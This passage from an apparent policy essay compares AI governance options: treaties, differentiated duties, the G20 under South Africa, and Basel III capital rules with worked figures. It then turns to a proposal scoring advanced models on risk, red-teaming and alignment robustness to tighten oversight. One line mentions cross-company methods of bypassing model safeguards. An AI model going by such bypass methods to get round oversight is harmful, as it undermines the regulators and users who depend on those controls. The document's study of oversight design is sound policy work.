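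A treaty could give all these countries the same limit and reduce the reward for moving. It could also require governments to share evidence, which a small country can't do by itself. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The states with the most power over AI production can refuse, or insist on provisions so weak that they wouldn't have to change anything. In November 2026, neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call, even though it set no limits on risk.

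### One minimum or different duties

Countries that wanted a treaty would still have to agree on whose threshold to use. The New Delhi brief proposes extending the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI infrastructure. Under this principle, which governments adopted in the 1992 UN climate convention, every country shares the duty to protect the climate, but those that have done more of the damage and have more money must do more.

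There are good reasons to apply it to AI. A few companies in rich countries and China own most of the computing power, while poorer countries provide much of the data work. Making Ghana pay as much as the United States to inspect moderation centres would be unfair, and Ghana probably couldn't afford it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, calls for "interoperability, not uniformity" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). This would leave each country free to set rules that suit its own conditions. The South Centre also wants compulsory technology transfer and a global fund to finance AI infrastructure.

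The case for one minimum standard in all countries is strongest for labour. A video of a murder harms a moderator as much in Accra as in Dublin. If the treaty allowed six hours of such videos a day in poor countries and two in rich ones, it would give companies a reason to send the work to poor countries. Their governments might even ask for the higher figure to attract jobs. Meta would then have lighter duties, even though it can easily afford the stricter rule.

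Climate negotiations also show how giving countries different obligations can break an agreement. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets only for developed countries. The United States never ratified it, partly because China had no target. An AI treaty that copied the division between developed and developing countries could have the same problem, since it might give lighter obligations to China, one of the two countries that dominate AI development.

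The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set the same eventual limit for every country but gave poorer countries more time and financial help. Developed countries had to stop producing and using most chlorofluorocarbons by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Richer countries also paid into a fund to help the others switch. A treaty on data work could similarly set one limit on exposure to disturbing content, give poorer governments longer to build up inspectorates, and charge the lead firms for inspections. Companies would have to respect the limit from the start because they already have the money to comply, and the extra time would be for governments that lack inspectors.

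The treaty could set one formula for water limits, based on how much water a basin replenishes, and each country would use it to calculate its own limit. A company's duty to pay could depend on its share of the world's AI computing power rather than on whether its home country is officially classed as developing, which would avoid the dispute over China's status.

### Labour and minerals at the G20

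In 2025 South Africa had a chance to raise such matters internationally as president of the G20, a forum of large economies. Shobhit S. and Sanjay say objections from advanced economies diluted South Africa's proposals on labour and mineral extraction. They cite only a concept note for the country's AI task force, which South Africa wrote before the negotiations, so it can't be evidence of who objected later.

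Other documents partly support this account. G20 South Africa (2025) warned in its general plan for the presidency that the Global South could end up supplying "cheap, unskilled digital labour" and importing the finished products, and promised to highlight market concentration in AI. According to Harmse's *G20 Task Force Three*, an article in a South African farming magazine, the task force's own note went further and listed labour exploitation and environmental damage among AI's risks.

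By September these concerns had largely disappeared. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) from the task force covers data governance, public services, research, misinformation, and datasets in local and indigenous languages. Its main text does not address mining or the working conditions of data workers. Three days earlier, trade unions and researchers had complained in T20/L20's *Outcomes Statement* (2025) that labour perspectives were "largely unrepresented" in the G20 process.

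There is also evidence that an advanced economy objected, though not specifically to labour or minerals. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) reports that the United States rejected the declaration proposed for the digital ministers' meeting. South Africa instead had to publish the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), which didn't commit the members as a joint declaration would have. Research ICT Africa, which later helped organise the New Delhi roundtable, says the text avoided formal commitments on rights-based AI governance and on "digital and data justice".

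The claim about minerals is weaker. South Africa's general plan already treated critical minerals as a separate priority and didn't mention them in its section on AI. In November the G20 (2025) leaders' declaration welcomed a "voluntary, non-binding" minerals framework. According to the G20 Research Group's summary, the framework covers exploration, governance standards, local processing and skills. Minerals may therefore be missing from the AI statement because South Africa handled them separately, not because someone removed them. The leaders also endorsed decent work and respect for labour rights, but only as general principles of industrial policy.

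Not everyone in the Global South saw the result as a defeat. The South Centre (2025) supported the task force chair's statement and said the group's work had addressed priorities that developing countries championed. This view is compatible with a loss on labour, because many governments may have cared more about access to computing power and funding. Labour exploitation was in the early plans but not in the final main text, and the documents don't show which governments took it out.

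### How Basel III works

If a binding agreement is out of reach, governments could coordinate as bank regulators do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agreed on rules called Basel III, partly so that banks could absorb losses without collapsing or needing a public rescue.

The rules require each bank to fund part of its business with core capital, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. The amount required depends on how risky the bank's assets are. Suppose a bank holds $40 billion in government bonds with a risk weight of zero, $100 billion in home loans weighted at 30 percent, and $70 billion in business loans weighted at 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets total $100 billion (0 + 30 + 70), although it owns assets worth $210 billion.

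Core capital must be at least 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, or $4.5 billion for this bank. The bank should also hold a buffer of another 2.5 percent, which brings the total to 7 percent, or $7 billion. If its capital falls into the buffer, the bank can keep operating but must retain more of its earnings, which limits dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

| Core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Most the bank may pay out from its earnings |
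|---|---|
| Above 7% | No limit under this rule |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 60% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 40% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 20% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | Nothing |

If the bank starts with $7.5 billion of core capital and loses $1.3 billion on bad loans, it has $6.2 billion left, or 6.2 percent. When it next earns $1 billion, it can pay out at most $400 million. The $600 million it keeps raises its capital to $6.8 billion, and it can then pay out up to 60 percent of its earnings. Shareholders face smaller payouts early, while the bank can still recover and its customers can still use their accounts.

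The 7 percent level is close to a baseline, and the 4.5 percent level is close to a redline. The match isn't exact, because Basel III expects banks to use the buffer in bad times and doesn't treat this as a violation. A bank that falls below 4.5 percent has broken the minimum, and its supervisor can intervene much more forcefully. In the United States, for example, the bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and accept limits on its growth, and regulators can take it over if its condition keeps worsening.

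A similar scale of penalties would help enforce limits on data work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a contractor employs 1,000 moderators and the law requires counselling for all of them. If forty lose it, coverage falls to 96 percent, and the regulator could require the developer to pay for their care and stop sending the contractor extra work. At 90 percent, the regulator could also bar the developer from launching new products that use the contractor's labels. Only below 80 percent would the developer have to withdraw existing products. The regulator could then act when forty moderators lose counselling without shutting down a model that millions of people use.

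Graduated consequences don't suit every condition. Any dollar of capital can replace another, but good care for 960 of 1,000 moderators doesn't help the other forty. A single confirmed case of forced labour should be enough to trigger a serious consequence.

### Adoption without a treaty

The Basel Committee can't order any country to do anything. Its members agree on standards, and each member writes them into its own law or banking rules. The committee checks whether members have done so and publishes the results. Many countries outside the committee have adopted parts of the rules because investors and foreign supervisors are more willing to trust banks that follow them.

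This avoids the long process of ratifying a treaty, but members can still delay. The United States missed the committee's January 2023 deadline for the last part of Basel III. In 2024 the EU postponed its new rules on trading risk because it worried that its banks would be at a disadvantage if foreign competitors didn't face the same costs. With or without a treaty, a country has little reason to go first if it thinks others will cheat.

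The committee's membership is another problem. South Africa is the only African member, so Kenya has no seat. If an AI committee had similar membership, Kenyan moderators might get a standard their government had no part in writing.

### From banks to AI models

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a version of these rules for advanced AI. "Macro-prudential" regulation deals with risks that build up across an industry, which a regulator might miss by checking one company at a time. The proposal covers models that developers use internally for research, testing and production, but it doesn't set limits on wages, water or exposure to disturbing content.

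Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government office, which would pass them to specialist groups that could respond. The office would also look for patterns across companies, such as a method of bypassing safeguards that works on two developers' models. Three scores, which Mehta illustrates with a hypothetical research agent, would determine how strict each model's controls should be.

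| Score | What it estimates | The agent's result | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | How much damage the model could do if it misbehaved | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | How thoroughly experts have tested it for dangerous behaviour | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently it behaves safely under pressure | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

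The first score multiplies training compute by the model's autonomy and reach, each rated from 0 to 1. The agent took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It scores 3.15 × 10²⁵ with the best estimates of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which keeps it out of the strictest tier. But its developer has disclosed only some of the agent's capabilities, so the regulator uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. That doubles the score and puts the agent in the strictest tier.

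The second score discounts tests by people who work for the developer or who had limited access to the model. Testers spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but only 588 count toward this score. Because the agent fails on all three scores, the developer has to cut off its access to the company's code pipeline until an independent audit, stop adding users, and arrange more outside testing.

The rule on incomplete disclosure may be the most useful part for limits on production. A regulator who couldn't inspect a foreign data centre could assume that its cooling system used as much water as its design allowed. The operator could then lower that estimate by releasing the meter readings. This would cost a small country less than an investigation abroad, but the regulator would still need some power over the operator, such as control of a permit or a contract.

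Mehta also borrows the idea that requirements should tighten when risk is growing quickly. Bank supervisors can demand a larger buffer during a lending boom, and AI regulators would similarly tighten requirements when capabilities surged across the industry. Companies with the largest footprint would face the strictest rules, as the biggest international banks do. Mehta's example shows how controls tighten, but it includes no equivalent of the 4.5 percent figure for banks, so there is no set score at which the developer would have to shut the model down.

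### Where the comparison fails

Mehta acknowledges that a bank's capital is much easier to verify than an AI model's safety. Accountants can check that a bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital, but no such equation exists for autonomy or robustness. Investors also constantly reassess a bank by trading its shares and bonds, which can warn a supervisor of trouble. AI capabilities can change within weeks, while credit booms usually take years. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of cash, but nobody has a comparable way to rescue the public from a dangerous model that has already spread.

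Even bank capital can be manipulated. Large banks are allowed to use their own models to estimate risk, which gives them a reason to choose favourable assumptions. Under the final Basel III rules, the result must be at least 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard formula. If a bank's risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the formula and $60 billion under its own model, it must use $72.5 billion. Mehta wants AI developers to publish both their own score and a standard one, so that outsiders can see the difference. But regulators took years to develop the standard formula for banks, and there isn't one for AI yet.

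Some limits on AI production fit the Basel model better than AI safety does. Water use and working hours are measured in ordinary units, and a wrong estimate in the first year probably won't cause a global disaster. Regulators could therefore try graduated consequences and adjust them based on the results.

Getting the important countries to participate would be harder. Mehta thinks agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to stop companies from moving to avoid the rules. That is plausible for developers of advanced models, which need those markets. Such an agreement would protect moderators in Nairobi only if the rules also covered contractors abroad. Mehta concedes that the American agencies in the proposal currently have no mandate to enforce it and that the US government favours less regulation. The governments that wrote Basel III had just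 paid to rescue their own banks, whereas much of the harm from data work and mining falls on people in countries that would have little say in the rules.
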